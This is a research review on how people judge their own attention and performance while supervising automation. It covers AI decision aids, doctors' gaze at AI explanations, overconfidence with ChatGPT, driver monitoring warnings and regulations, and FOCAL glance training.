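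In two experiments reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) also traced wrong decisions to incomplete checking, inattentive checking, and discounting evidence that contradicts the aid. The same three people ran both studies, so this is not independent confirmation. The distinction is still useful, because a reminder to check more would help only with incomplete checking.

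### Doctors who wore eye trackers

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) compared what doctors thought of an AI system's explanations with how much they looked at them. In a simulated hospital room, 19 intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin, choosing doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that supports blood pressure. A large screen then displayed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, with four kinds of explanation beside it, and the doctors could change their doses. Some of the recommendations were unsafe.

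The doctors did give more attention to unsafe advice. Their eyes came to rest on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in the unsafe scenarios and 75 times in the safe ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers note that they had too few doctors to detect a modest one.

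After the session, the doctors rated how useful each of the four explanations had been. The ratings did not correlate with how often they had looked at any of them. The explanation that showed examples from the system's training data scored only 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general. Yet relative to its size on the screen, the doctors looked at it more than at any other explanation, about six times as much as chance would predict. They may have looked at it so much because they couldn't make sense of it.

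Nagendran and colleagues reasonably conclude that self-reports alone miss important parts of how doctors use these tools, but their result does not show that the doctors misjudged their own attention. A chart can be useful after a two-second look, so doctors who knew exactly where they had looked could still give usefulness ratings unrelated to their gaze. Nobody asked the doctors how long they had spent on each explanation. With 19 people, a correlation also has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant.

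Doctors may have taken in less from the AI screen than the number of looks suggests. They blinked about 20 times a minute while looking at it, compared with about 15 for the patient or the vital signs monitor and 6 for the paper chart. The researchers treat frequent blinking as a sign of lower concentration, but this is weak evidence because the blinking could also reflect the display or the kind of reading it required.

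*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking in AI-Assisted Chest Radiograph Interpretation* makes a similar argument about chest X-rays. Accuracy, ratings and whether the reader adopted the advice may not show whether they looked at the part of the image the advice was about. A radiologist can agree with the software after studying the image or after only glancing at its verdict, and the final report would be the same.

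Doctors can describe how they check a system's advice, but their descriptions can't reveal lapses they failed to notice. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians diagnosed cases with a system that was sometimes wrong. The researchers used think-aloud sessions, interviews and questionnaires to identify five patterns of decision-making, and found that physicians monitored their own reasoning while they weighed the advice. Thinking aloud can also change how people approach a task, as Nagendran and colleagues point out. A doctor who has to explain every step may check more carefully than one working alone.

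### Estimating a score achieved with an AI assistant

Research on AI assistants has more participants, but they estimate how many questions they answered correctly, which is a judgement of their performance rather than their attention.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, with ChatGPT beside each one. Participants had to message the chatbot at least once per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. In a second study, the researchers promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate and added a group that worked without AI.

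| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised people's scores by more than three points, about as much as they expected, but people without AI overestimated themselves just as much as people with it. The title of Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore misleading. The first study did seem to support it, because people with ChatGPT were more biased than 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in earlier research. But the two groups were recruited at different times, and the difference disappeared when Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group. "None the wiser"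 is a fair summary, since AI improved people's scores without making them better at judging their own performance.

The participants with ChatGPT also had little sense of which of their answers were wrong. Fernandes and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer of their own than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no insight and 1 means perfect insight. The average was 0.62 with AI in both studies, and 0.61 without it. In the first study, average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones.

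People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20). This may be because people who rate themselves generously on one questionnaire also do so on the next. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation.

### Overrating the assistant or overrating oneself

The overestimates might reflect what people thought of ChatGPT rather than what they thought of themselves. After the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 17.7 of the 20 problems. It actually solved 13.65 on average over 100 runs, so they overrated the chatbot by about four points, slightly more than they overrated their joint score. (A few people seem to have entered impossible scores above 20, but two of the four performance groups without any sign of this averaged 17.7 and 18.0.)

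Someone who pasted in every question and copied out every answer could therefore have known that they hadn't checked anything. If they believed that ChatGPT got nearly 18 problems right, it was reasonable to estimate 17 for themselves, even though that belief was wrong. Their mistake would be like that of a driver who knows they aren't watching the road but thinks the car can cope.

But overrating the chatbot can't be the whole explanation, because people without AI also overestimated, by 3.9 points. The two groups may have overestimated for different reasons, which a single estimate at the end can't separate. The result also depends on how good the assistant is. These participants used a May 2024 version of ChatGPT that got about two-thirds of the problems right. With an assistant that solved 19 out of 20, the same estimate of 17 would be too low, even if the person had checked just as little.

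In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), the average error did go the other way. The 704 participants scored higher, on average, than they had predicted on a final test marked out of six. People who had no AI underestimated their score by 0.93 points and people who had AI without any extra support by 0.53, while three groups with added feedback, rewards or both fell in between. The differences among the five groups were not significant overall. The gap between the no-AI group and the group with AI alone would be significant if it were the only comparison, but with ten possible pairs of groups, one could easily reach that level by chance.

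The test may partly explain why people underestimated their scores. Of the 146 people without AI, 64 got either every question right or every question wrong. If most of the 64 had full marks, most of them could not have overestimated. The researchers measured insight into individual answers with the same area under the curve that Fernandes and colleagues used. People without AI averaged 0.75 and people with AI alone averaged 0.70, and again the five groups did not differ significantly.

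Neither study asked people how carefully they had checked the AI's answers, but Fernandes and colleagues did ask participants in the first study to describe how they had used the chatbot, and sorted the descriptions by type. Of the 246 people, 145 described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in questions and accepting its answers, and 53 said they had used it to verify answers they had worked out themselves.

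The researchers also had a complete record of the chats, which contained 11,944 messages. About three-quarters of these mostly repeated the problem. That fits the group's descriptions of pasting, but it doesn't show whether the 53 people who said they had worked out their own answers really had. Comparing each person's description with their messages would help, since someone who claims to have verified an answer but pasted in the problem two seconds after it appeared probably had not solved it first. Even this would miss some checking, because a person can read the chatbot's reasoning closely, find nothing wrong and type nothing more.

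## Interfaces that monitor attention and report it back

If drivers misjudge their own attention, a car that measures it could correct them. Many cars with Level 2 systems already have a driver monitoring system that warns drivers who seem inattentive. Researchers have hardly tested whether such warnings also make drivers better judges of their own attention.

### From sensor to alarm

A monitoring system infers attention from a physical signal. Some cars measure the turning force on the steering wheel, some sense touch on its rim, and others use a camera to track the driver's eyes, eyelids or head. When the signal crosses a threshold, such as five seconds with no hands on the wheel, the car warns the driver, and the warnings become stronger if the driver doesn't respond.

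In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) describe the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot, which at the time relied only on steering force.

1. A small grey icon of hands on a wheel appears on the central screen. A blue light flashes, and a message tells the driver to turn the wheel slightly. There is no sound.
2. The icon turns red, the light flashes faster and a short tone sounds.
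3. Two short tones sound.
4. A large red icon appears with a continuous tone. The car slows down, and the driver cannot use Autopilot again on that trip (a lockout).

The silent first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds, though the car sometimes skipped stages. Carmakers start with a silent warning to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. They add sound later because a driver looking at a phone won't see an icon.

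Setting a threshold for a camera is harder, because drivers often look away from the road safely. Donmez, Boyle and Lee (2007), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 4)*, combined the current glance with other recent ones:

$$\gamma = 0.2\,\beta_1 + 0.8\,\beta_2,$$

where $\beta_1$ is how long the driver has been looking away now and $\beta_2$ is the total time they have looked away in the last three seconds. A mild warning appeared when $\gamma$ passed 2 seconds and a stronger one when it passed 2.5.

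For a single glance of up to three seconds, $\gamma$ is the length of the glance. If a driver looks away for 1.3 seconds, checks the road for 0.4 seconds and looks away for another 1.3, $\gamma$ is 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.34, so the mild warning appears. A two-second limit on single glances would not have triggered a warning.

### What the sensors miss

Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN's rules for Level 2 systems, also acknowledges that the monitoring it requires, which looks for physical signs, cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Such monitoring can therefore miss a driver who is daydreaming or arguing on a hands-free call.

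Steering-wheel sensors also produce false alarms. In Mueller's study, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel just before 52% of the reminders that ended at the first stage, but presumably weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register. Cameras can fail to capture where drivers are looking. Donmez and colleagues had to drop seven of their 36 drivers because the eye tracker was unreliable. In Mueller's study, people coded the drivers' gaze from video but couldn't do so for about a third of the first-stage reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

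### Correcting the glance or the judgement

Feedback can make a driver look up now, or it can teach them to recognise when they have looked away too long, so that they look up next time without a warning. The American road safety regulator NHTSA makes a related distinction between real-time feedback, which redirects attention but may not change how willing drivers are to do other things while driving, and post-drive feedback, which aims to change their behaviour.

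Researchers can test the immediate effect of warnings by comparing drivers' glances and braking with and without them. To test the effect on self-judgement, they would need drivers to rate their own attention before seeing any feedback, and then check whether the gap between ratings and measurements shrinks, preferably after the feedback has stopped. A system could improve glances and braking without making drivers better judges of their own attention. Donmez and colleagues warn that drivers may become more comfortable with phone conversations if they come to depend on a system to spot danger.

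Their 2007 experiment tested the immediate effect. In a simulator, 16 young and 13 middle-aged drivers followed a car that braked 12 times in each 15-minute drive. On three of the four drives, they could also earn ten cents for each matching phrase they found in a scrolling list, a task meant to resemble choosing a song. On two of those three drives, a warning lit up when $\gamma$ passed the thresholds, either on the screen with the list or on the dashboard.

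With warnings, drivers looked at the list less often, wherever the warning appeared, but their braking and steering did not improve significantly. The experiment doesn't show whether the warnings gave drivers a better idea of how distracted they were.

### A report after the drive

*Mitigating driver distraction with retrospective and concurrent feedback* (Donmez, Boyle and Lee, 2008) describes a second simulator experiment, which added a report at the end of each trip. The 48 drivers, aged 18 to 21, did four seven-minute drives with the same list task. One group had no feedback, another received the report, and a third received both the report and the live warnings. The report showed a timeline of incidents, such as speeding, following too closely or leaving the lane, and how distracted the driver had been at the time. Drivers who had no incidents on a trip received praise in the report.

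On the last drive, when the car ahead braked, drivers with the trip report lifted their foot off the accelerator 0.34 seconds sooner than drivers without feedback (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.67). Drivers with both kinds of feedback did so 0.41 seconds sooner (0.07 to 0.76). At the 73 km/h speed limit, a car travels about seven metres in 0.34 seconds. Only drivers with both kinds of feedback looked at the road for longer between glances at the list, by 0.46 seconds on average.

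After every drive, Donmez and colleagues also asked the drivers about their driving. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with each statement.

| Statement | No feedback | Trip report | Trip report and live warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My driving was safe" | 24% | 57% | 61% |
| The list task worsened my driving | 99% | 81% | 86% |

Drivers with feedback felt safer and reacted sooner than drivers without it, so the two groups' perceptions of risk matched their relative performance. Donmez and colleagues take the higher perceived risk among drivers without feedback as a sign that they knew the task was impairing them. If so, these drivers already had some insight without feedback.

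The results don't show that feedback improved anyone's judgement. Some drivers had just read a report praising them for a drive without incidents, and may have repeated its assessment in their ratings. Drivers who had been told nothing could rely only on the general belief that the task was harmful. To tell whether drivers had learned from the report or were repeating it, the researchers would have needed ratings made before drivers saw it.

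Across all the drives, drivers were more likely to report a high risk when they had sped or left their lane more often, and less likely when they had looked at the road for longer. This result is also limited evidence that drivers knew how they were doing, because the analysis pooled the three groups. The group with both kinds of feedback had the longest looks at the road and also felt less at risk than the group with no feedback. Part of the relationship could therefore come from differences between the groups rather than from drivers' insight into their own glances.

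A report every seven minutes is also far more feedback than most drivers would read. Donmez and colleagues cite a five-month study in which drivers could view reports on a personal web page. Their driving became safer at first, but the effect faded as they visited the page less. Donmez and colleagues also cite a study in which 26 teenage drivers had fewer incidents over six months of feedback, but that study had no comparison group.

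In *Distraction Detection and Mitigation Through Driver Feedback*, a report for NHTSA, Lee, Moeckli and colleagues (2013) concluded that no single sensor, algorithm or countermeasure was optimal, because an algorithm that suits one kind of warning may not suit another. Direct evidence on self-judgement comes instead from the test track, where feedback from researchers improved drivers' calibration on only one of four tasks.

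### A month with Autopilot

To study how people adapt to warnings on real roads, Mueller and colleagues lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 drivers, 12 of them men, who had never used a Level 2 system. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, 72 of which escalated beyond the first stage.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
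| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

By the fourth week, drivers were getting a reminder about every three miles but seldom let one escalate. In the ten seconds before, during and after each reminder, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks. The share of time spent looking away from both the road and the screen and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Once a reminder stopped, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

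Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the warnings became unpleasant. This is somewhat better supported than the claim that drivers learned to respond faster. The reminders got shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel did not get faster at putting one back. They may have learned which input cancels a reminder most quickly, which would shorten it without making them more alert.

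Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder but 56% of the time during it, because they turned to the screen that showed the message.

The effect on safety is uncertain. Many short lapses may be less dangerous than a few long ones, and the drop in escalated warnings suggests that the long ones became rarer. The researchers examined only the seconds around reminders, so they don't know how attentive drivers were over whole trips. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts. One of them had 12 and tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of those, once within two seconds.

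### Satisfying the sensor

Force on the wheel is at first a fair sign of attention, because a driver who is steering usually produces it. Once drivers learn that a nudge cancels the reminder, they can nudge the wheel without otherwise steering, and the force then shows only that they noticed the reminder. In 126 cases, drivers cancelled a reminder by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) quotes the IIHS president, who says that if drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly what they are trained to do.

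Drivers could learn this without meaning to cheat. Suppose someone reads messages on a quiet motorway, feels uneasy after ten seconds and looks up. If the car has a reminder, they no longer need that unease, because a flashing light marks the moment to respond. They nudge the wheel, the light goes out, and the car carries on safely. After a few hundred repetitions, they may believe they supervise well because they always respond to the light. The reminder would then make them worse at judging their own attention while improving their record with the system. This is only a possibility, because Mueller and colleagues didn't ask drivers how attentive they thought they were.

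A camera is harder to trick than a steering-force sensor, because the driver has to look up and might see something useful. But a brief look can still pass the check. Under the UN rules, a car may count a driver as visually re-engaged after as little as 200 milliseconds if the situation allows, far less than the roughly seven seconds that Lu and colleagues cite for regaining situation awareness.

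### When the warning and the driver disagree

A driver who gets a warning while feeling attentive has to decide whether to believe it. The answer depends on how often the system is wrong, which most drivers have no way of knowing. In an invented example, a driver is inattentive for 30 of 100 minutes. The system issues a warning in 12 of those minutes and misses the other 18 because the driver is daydreaming with their eyes on the road. It also issues a false warning in 7 of the 70 attentive minutes.

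| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Attentive | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

Of the 19 warnings, 7 are false, so a driver who disputes a warning will be right more than a third of the time. After a few false warnings, the driver may dismiss correct ones too. In an earlier experiment by Donmez and colleagues, drivers trusted the system less when it responded wrongly to the road.

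It can also be a mistake to treat the absence of a warning as proof of attention. The driver in the example is inattentive in 18 of the 81 minutes without a warning, or 22%, which is not much lower than the overall rate of 30%. Unlike a false alarm, a missed lapse produces no signal for the driver to question, and these are the lapses that people find hardest to notice unaided.

Warnings are more helpful when drivers can check them against their own experience. "Look at the road" is easy to check, and so is a trip report that names an incident, such as following too closely. A coffee-cup symbol or a general attention score is harder to check. The Dutch examiners who couldn't see why their car had prompted them to take over had this problem, and some began to doubt themselves without cause.

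When a driver and a monitoring system disagree about whether the driver is attending, regulations sometimes determine whose judgment prevails. UN Regulation 171 defines driver disengagement as "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan and intervene safely. A driver who is sure they are attending must still respond to the system, or the car will eventually stop. The EU's rules on distraction warnings for ordinary driving let the driver switch off the warning or the whole system until they next start the car.

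### Predicting readiness from the body

People in the British simulator decided for themselves when they were ready to take over, and many took over without checking their mirrors. A Level 3 car might instead estimate the driver's readiness from signals that the driver can't easily fake.

AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes an experiment in which 32 people played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car until the car reached its limits and they had to take over. The researchers recorded gaze, pupils, heart rate and galvanic skin response (how sweating changes the skin's electrical conductance), and trained several kinds of model to predict takeover performance. Predictions were best with data from the 11 seconds before the takeover. Skin response was the most useful signal, followed by heart rate. Models fitted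 to an individual driver looked promising.

Skin response mostly reflects arousal, which a good game of Tetris can raise. Skin response may help predict who takes over well, but it doesn't show whether a driver knows about the lorry alongside. Kim and Jo (below) object that drivers would have to wear sensors for such measures. A personal model also needs a record of each driver's takeovers, which should be rare in a good Level 3 car.

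In *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, Kim and Jo (2026) had 46 people text, drink or watch the road in a simulator before a takeover request. Without using body sensors, they trained a model to identify those who needed more than four seconds to take over. The UN's Level 3 rules require a car to escalate a request that has gone unanswered for four seconds. The model was right 77% of the time. Doing another task, looking less at the road and being older were all associated with slower takeovers.

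Whether 77% accuracy is good depends on how common slow takeovers are. If half are slow, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model is a real improvement. If only one in five is slow, always predicting a fast takeover would be right 80% of the time. Some of the model's accuracy must also come from knowing what the driver was doing, which helps predict that texting will slow drivers down but not which of two texting drivers will be slower.

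Self-reports played a small part in the model. Participants answered a questionnaire about their general driving habits, such as whether they drive impatiently, rather than their readiness to take over at that moment. The scores did not correlate with takeover time, though including them made the model more robust.

Drivers' estimates of their state at a given moment may be more useful. Kim and Jo describe a model by Liang and colleagues in which drivers' perceived spare capacity was the most influential predictor of takeover time, but they point out that a car couldn't use this rating because drivers gave it after taking over. The timing also makes the rating weaker evidence that drivers can judge their own capacity, since someone who has just handled a takeover badly has a reason to say they had little to spare. Researchers could compare drivers' judgment with the model fairly by asking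 drivers, just before a takeover request, to predict how quickly they could respond.

Besides measuring whether drivers are ready to take over, a car can help them get ready. In the AAA Foundation's second experiment, with 12 people, a red box flashed around the side mirror when another vehicle was about to enter the blind spot during a takeover. With this warning, drivers were less likely to hit a second hazard.

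### What the rules require

The EU has required distraction warnings since 7 July 2024 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590*, 2023). Under the *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (European Commission, 2023), the car must warn a driver who looks down, roughly at their lap, phone or the lower controls, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. Difficult conditions can add up to 1.5 seconds to these limits. The warning must be visible and include a sound or something the driver can feel.

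These limits are generous. At 50 km/h a car covers about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. At 49 km/h, under the longer limit, it could cover 82 metres before a warning. Manufacturers may set stricter limits, but they don't have to add up separate glances as Donmez's formula does. The timer must ignore very brief looks up, and the manufacturer sets the tolerance at 50 milliseconds or more. With a tolerance of a tenth of a second, a driver could repeatedly look down for three seconds and up for half a second without getting a warning, even though their eyes would be off the road 86% of the time.

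Looking through the windows doesn't trigger the mandatory distraction warning, so a driver staring at an accident on the other carriageway gets no alert. Detecting cognitive distraction is optional. The European Commission requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms, but its standard spot checks use test drivers without glasses, hats or beards unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, is stricter about Level 2 driving. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and the system can't switch on unless the monitoring works. The regulation also sets deadlines for the car to respond after the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

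| Time | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | Request to hold the wheel |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | |
| 13 s | Instruction to take control immediately | |
| 15 s | | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 18 s | Car starts its response to an unavailable driver | |
| 25 s | | Car starts its response to an unavailable driver |

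The hands-on request can come up to five seconds later if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. The final response brings the car to a stop. At 110 km/h, a driver who never looks up could travel 550 metres before that response begins. If the response occurs more than once, the car must block the system until the next start. Unlike the EU's distraction rules, the regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

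Both sets of rules are changing. In March 2026, UN members voted 35 to 0 for a worldwide regulation on distraction warnings modelled on the EU's rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). In June they adopted a further revision of Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the arguments made before the revision was adopted. Norway's representative welcomed stronger driver monitoring but warned that more hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres could bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and was not a response to safety problems.

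In cars that allow hands-free driving, monitoring depends mainly on the driver's gaze. Drivers can no longer pass the attention check by nudging the wheel, but they also lose the one physical task that Level 2 driving still required of them.

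## Training people to judge their attention better

A car's warnings help only while the car is monitoring the driver. Training might instead give people a better sense of their own attention, which they would keep when they changed cars. The main example for drivers is a programme designed to shorten their glances away from the road. Researchers asked only later whether it also made drivers better judges of those glances.

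### How FOCAL works

FOCAL (Forward Concentration and Attention Learning), a 45-minute computer programme from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, teaches young drivers to keep each look inside the car under two seconds. The trainee starts with a test that imitates searching a map while driving. The top half of the screen plays a one-minute video filmed from a driver's seat, and the bottom half holds a map. Only one half is visible at a time, and the trainee switches between them with the keyboard. They have to click on pedestrians, vehicles and signs in the video while searching the map for street names. The programme times each "glance" at the map from the key presses, so it doesn't need an eye tracker.

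After four of these videos come four modules, which Unverricht describes.

1. **Feedback.** The trainee rewatches the video in which they took their longest look at the map. The screen goes black for every period they spent on the map, which shows them how much of the road they missed.
2. **Timer.** The same video plays again, and a timer counts the seconds during each black period.
3. **Three-second limit.** At first the programme hides the map automatically after three seconds. Then the trainee has to switch back unaided, and repeats the video if a look ran over or they got a street name wrong, up to three times.
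4. **Two-second limit.** The exercise is the same with a shorter limit.

The trainee then takes the first test again.

Trainees see the length of their own glances in the timer module, but they don't have to guess it first, so they never find out how accurate their guess would have been. The manual exercises in the last two modules come closer to training this judgement, because the trainee has to sense when two seconds are nearly up. These exercises teach people to end a look in time, but may not teach them to say, after a drive, how many of their looks were too long.

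FOCAL shortens glances. Unverricht cites a test on real roads in which 25% of trained drivers' glances into the car lasted more than two seconds, compared with 32% for untrained drivers. In a simulator study, the benefit was still present up to four months after training.

### Thirty-six young drivers

Unverricht tested whether FOCAL also improves self-judgement by giving it to half of the 36 young drivers and having the other half spend 45 minutes reading parts of the Virginia Driver's Manual. All the drivers then completed four simulated drives without other traffic. On a straight stretch of each drive, they had 15 seconds to look up a place in the navigation app Waze and say how far away it was. *Minding the Gap* is the journal version of the trial.

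| Measure | FOCAL | Driver's manual |
|---|---|---|
| Glances away from the road longer than 2 s | 20% | 36% |
| Glances away from the road longer than 3 s | 8% | 16% |
| Waze questions answered correctly | 40% | 30% |
| Average self-rating after each drive (out of 10) | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Difference score | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The trained drivers took shorter looks, but more of them. Adding up the counts in Unverricht's one-second bands gives 96 glances longer than two seconds in the trained group and 141 in the other. The trained group's count is about a third lower, a smaller difference than in the percentages, because extra short looks also lower the share of long ones.

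If every glance lasted the midpoint of its band, the same counts imply that trained drivers had their eyes off the road for roughly 44 of the 60 seconds they spent on the task, and the others for roughly 46. It would be more accurate to say that trained drivers divided nearly the same time away into shorter glances than to say, as *Minding the Gap* (2020) does, that they kept their attention on the road more. Shorter glances are still useful, because a driver who looks up every second and a half has a better chance of seeing the car ahead brake.

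Some drivers still had bad habits after training. Three of the 18 trained drivers looked away for more than two seconds in over 37% of their glances, while two of the untrained drivers did so in fewer than 10%.

### Better judgement or lower ratings

Unverricht considers the trained drivers better calibrated because their average difference score (rating minus measurement) did not differ significantly from zero, while the untrained drivers' score was significantly above zero. The two groups' scores also differed significantly (p = 0.004).

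That comparison uses signed scores, so it doesn't show that the trained drivers made smaller errors. Group averages of −0.2 and +0.2 would differ just as significantly, although they are equally far from zero. In this trial the trained group's average was only 0.08 closer to zero, and the 95% confidence interval for that average ran from −0.37 to 0.05. In an earlier pilot, trained drivers averaged −0.31, a significant underestimate.

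Training can lower the difference score without giving drivers more insight. The score falls if drivers perform better or rate themselves lower, and both happened here. The same data can be read as showing that training made calibration worse. The trained drivers kept 80% of their glances to two seconds or less but rated themselves 5.5 out of 10, while the untrained drivers kept 64% within the limit and rated themselves 6.4. If a rating of 6.4 means "64% of my glances were short enough", the untrained drivers were right on average and the trained drivers rated themselves 25 points too low. Drivers may not have meant their ratings that way, but the conclusion that training improved calibration is weak because it reverses with the choice of scale.

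The drop in ratings is uncertain because it was barely significant (p = 0.04) in an analysis that treated each driver's four ratings as if they came from four different people.

Trained drivers might plausibly rate themselves lower for two reasons. Someone who has just repeated several videos because a glance lasted too long probably applies a stricter standard than someone who has been reading about seat belts. They also have a better idea of how long two seconds is. The average ratings would look the same whether a stricter standard had made drivers more modest or a better sense of time had made them better informed.

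Unverricht considers a different objection, that trained drivers were still just as overconfident but had improved enough to match their opinion of themselves. The pilot seems to count against this, because its trained drivers had more long glances than those in the main trial (24% against 20%) and still underestimated themselves more. But the pilot used Google Maps instead of Waze, the gap is only four percentage points, and normalised scores from separate samples may not be comparable. The reply also doesn't address modesty.

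The trained group's Brier score was slightly worse, although not significantly, so it gives no sign of better judgement either. However, the trial collected only four judgements per driver and could easily have missed a real improvement.

A more direct test would check whether drivers gave lower ratings to the drives on which they took more long looks. General modesty can't produce that pattern because it lowers all of a driver's ratings. The trial collected a rating and a measurement for each drive, but Unverricht doesn't report this comparison.

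If the improvement is real, Unverricht suggests that training may have either made the map task less demanding, leaving drivers more attention for monitoring themselves, or given them better information about their own glances. Spare attention should also help drivers judge their speed and lane position, which FOCAL doesn't teach, while better information about glances should help them judge only their glances. Drivers rated their speed and lane keeping after every drive, so a similar trial could test this by also measuring their actual speed and lane position.

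### Telling drivers how they did

Roberts and colleagues had 24 drivers complete three blocks of driving on a test track. They told half of the drivers their results during the middle block, and gave nobody feedback in the first or last. The feedback helped only with holding a steady speed, the one task of the four on which drivers had misjudged themselves.

*Effect of performance feedback (or lack thereof) on driver calibration* (2012) reports less favourable results for feedback. It also describes 24 drivers on a test track, half of them with feedback, so it may well be an earlier analysis of the same experiment. Drivers became better calibrated over time with or without feedback. Feedback had no consistent effect, and in some cases the drivers who received it did worse than those who didn't.

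A benefit on one task out of four could be luck. If feedback did nothing and the tasks were independent, at least one of the four results would still be significant about 19% of the time. But feedback ought to help with speed, because drivers could see for themselves how they had done on the other three tasks. By the same reasoning, it should help people judge their attention, since they don't see their own lapses. The test-track studies didn't test this.

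Feedback may work partly by giving people something better to rely on than general beliefs. After each steering trial, Mole et al. (2017) asked people what proportion of the trial they had spent inside a target zone. Their estimates depended partly on their actual performance and partly on obvious cues such as speed, which they often weighted wrongly. Adding sound feedback improved the estimates, apparently because people relied less on those cues. Whether the improvement would last without the sound is a separate question.

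### Skill training and insight training

Training can also make self-judgement worse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving in Rain, Sleet, or Snow?*, a 2015 review by Horrey and colleagues found that teaching drivers particular skills, such as controlling a skid, had led to worse safety outcomes. Drivers became overconfident and may then have forgotten much of what they learned.

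Horrey and colleagues suggest "insight training" instead, in which drivers experience their own limitations directly. Gregersen compared skill training with insight training in a 1996 experiment with young drivers, and the skill-trained group was more overconfident. FOCAL has elements of both. It blacks out the road for as long as the trainee looked at the map, which shows them what they miss, and its timed exercises let them practice a skill.

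Lowering confidence helps only people who were overconfident. A general lesson about human limits is likely to lower everyone's self-rating, including that of drivers who already underrate themselves. Showing each trainee their own longest glance away is better in this respect, because a driver who never looks away for long gets a milder lesson.

Training drivers to take over from automation carries a risk similar to that of skid-control training. A driver who has practised taking over, and become quick at it, might decide that they can safely look away for longer.

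### Training confidence in the laboratory

Psychologists have tried to train self-judgement directly, using simpler tasks and far more practice than any driving study. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which 61 people decided which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They did this 270 times in each of eight training sessions, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 75% right. After every 27 trials, 29 participants earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while the other 32 earned points for how difficult the comparisons they could manage were.

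The researchers converted confidence ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The confidence points for each judgement were one minus its squared error, which is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. The table shows the points for each rating, and the average for someone who always gives that rating and is right 75% of the time.

| Rating | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
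|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

A cautious person who always answered 2 could raise their score from 0.64 to 0.81 by always answering 3, without gaining any ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

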